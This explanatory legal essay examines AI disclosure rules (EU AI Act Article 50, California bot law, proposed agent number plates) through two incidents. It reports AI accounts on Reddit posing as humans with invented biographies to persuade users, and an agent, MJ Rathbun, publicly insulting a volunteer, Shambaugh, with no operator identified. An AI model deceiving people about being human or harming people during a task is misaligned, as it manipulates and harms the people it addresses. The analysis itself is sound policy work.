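The main European rule on disclosure is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the people or companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, must design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI. Deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority, must label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

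Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. For systems on the market before August, that duty began on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Such a mark could help a platform detect AI text, but readers cannot see it.

The Reddit experiment and the attack on Shambaugh both happened before these duties applied. Article 50 probably would not have helped much even if they had happened later.

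The Zurich researchers worked outside the EU, but the Act can also cover AI output used inside it. They could have relied on an exclusion for systems built and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which researchers testing whether people can distinguish an AI voice from a human one need not tell them which they are hearing. The exclusion leaves research ethics rules in place, so the decision about disclosure would have returned to the university that had approved the study.

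Without the exclusion, the researchers could have pointed out that they had read every comment. The Commission accepts undisclosed AI text if humans properly review it and send it as the main participants in the conversation, but no researcher was taking part on Reddit as themselves. The exception for editorial responsibility would not have helped them either. William Fry notes that it requires fact-checking and a publicly identifiable person or organisation, whereas the researchers had approved invented biographies and asked for anonymity. Before considering that exception, a court would have to decide whether a comment meant to change one person's mind is text published to inform the public.

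Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent like MJ Rathbun must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, which is the disclosure Shambaugh lacked. This duty falls on the provider, but it is unclear who that would be. OpenClaw's developers could argue that they supply only a component, because their software needs someone else's language model to work. The operator, who put the pieces together, might count as the provider, but a regulator would first have to find the operator.

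The deployer's duties would probably not have applied to the operator, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include a private individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The duty to name the person behind an agent is also legally uncertain, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 50 more narrowly. Conventus Law, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, notes that the Act never uses the word "agent".

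Article 50 also does not oblige Reddit or GitHub to find hidden operators. The Commission only encourages platforms that host other people's AI content to preserve labels and help users recognise that content. A company that runs a bot on its own platform has wider duties, as the investigations of X over Grok's images illustrate.

### California's bot law

California has had a narrow law against undisclosed bots since July 2019. Section 17941 of its Business and Professions Code applies only when someone uses a bot to promote a sale or influence a vote, and misleads a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication.

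The Zurich researchers misled people about the bots' identity, but they were not selling anything or trying to influence an election. They might also have argued that their accounts were not bots, because a person had reviewed each comment. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition, which covers accounts whose posts are all or almost all "not the result of a person". MJ Rathbun's operator has a simpler defence, since the agent did not pretend to be human. The law exempts online platforms and does not give victims a right to sue, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* mentions that plaintiffs may try the state's unfair competition law instead.

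California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) proposed a broader rule, under which bots would have had to identify themselves at the start of a conversation and answer truthfully when asked what they were (BillTrack50, 2025). This rule would have suited the Reddit case much better. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because bots would have had to disclose what they were but not who ran them. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

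### Number plates for agents

Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce policies that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable. An identifier could work like a car's number plate. Everyone can see the number, but only a registry holds the owner's name and address, and it releases them only under set conditions. An agent's profile would show its number and an address for complaints. If the operator ignored a serious complaint, a court could order the registry to name them.

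A registry of bot operators would take away some people's anonymity, which has value even when they speak through a bot. A dissident might have a bot translate and publish reports because doing so by hand would be slower or more dangerous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. Hackers could steal the registry's records, and governments could demand them. Someone who wanted to silence a critic could also file a complaint just to learn the critic's name.

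When somebody sues the holder of an anonymous account, American courts generally require the plaintiff to show that the claim has some merit before they order the platform to identify the account holder. A registry of bot operators could apply the same test before it reveals who runs a bot.

Such orders may also reveal whose computer an agent is running on, so Shambaugh goes too far when he calls finding out impossible. He could not do it himself, but GitHub and the companies whose models the operator used may have had email addresses, connection records or payment details. A lawsuit to obtain them would have been slow and expensive, and hardly worth it for a volunteer insulted in a blog post. An identifier would mainly help by letting people make an ordinary complaint without paying for a lawsuit.

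Much of that benefit doesn't require knowing the operator's name. To rule out impostors, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do this, and they could stay anonymous. A platform could similarly require every agent account to have a verified contact, and suspend accounts whose contact doesn't answer complaints. Shambaugh's request could then have reached the operator on the first day. He still could not have claimed damages from a person he could not name, and a stubborn operator could have opened another account.

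An operator who wants to deceive people can also ignore the scheme and have the agent pose as a human, as the Reddit accounts did. To prevent this reliably, a platform would have to make all its users prove that they are human, and perhaps who they are. Millions of people would give up anonymity to catch a few hidden bots, which seems a bad trade-off for a forum where people discuss abuse or politics under pseudonyms. Identifiers therefore work better for careless operators than for malicious ones. If Shambaugh's estimate is right, MJ Rathbun's operator was probably careless. GitHub could start by requiring a verified contact for accounts that already present themselves as AI agents, without asking its human users for anything new.
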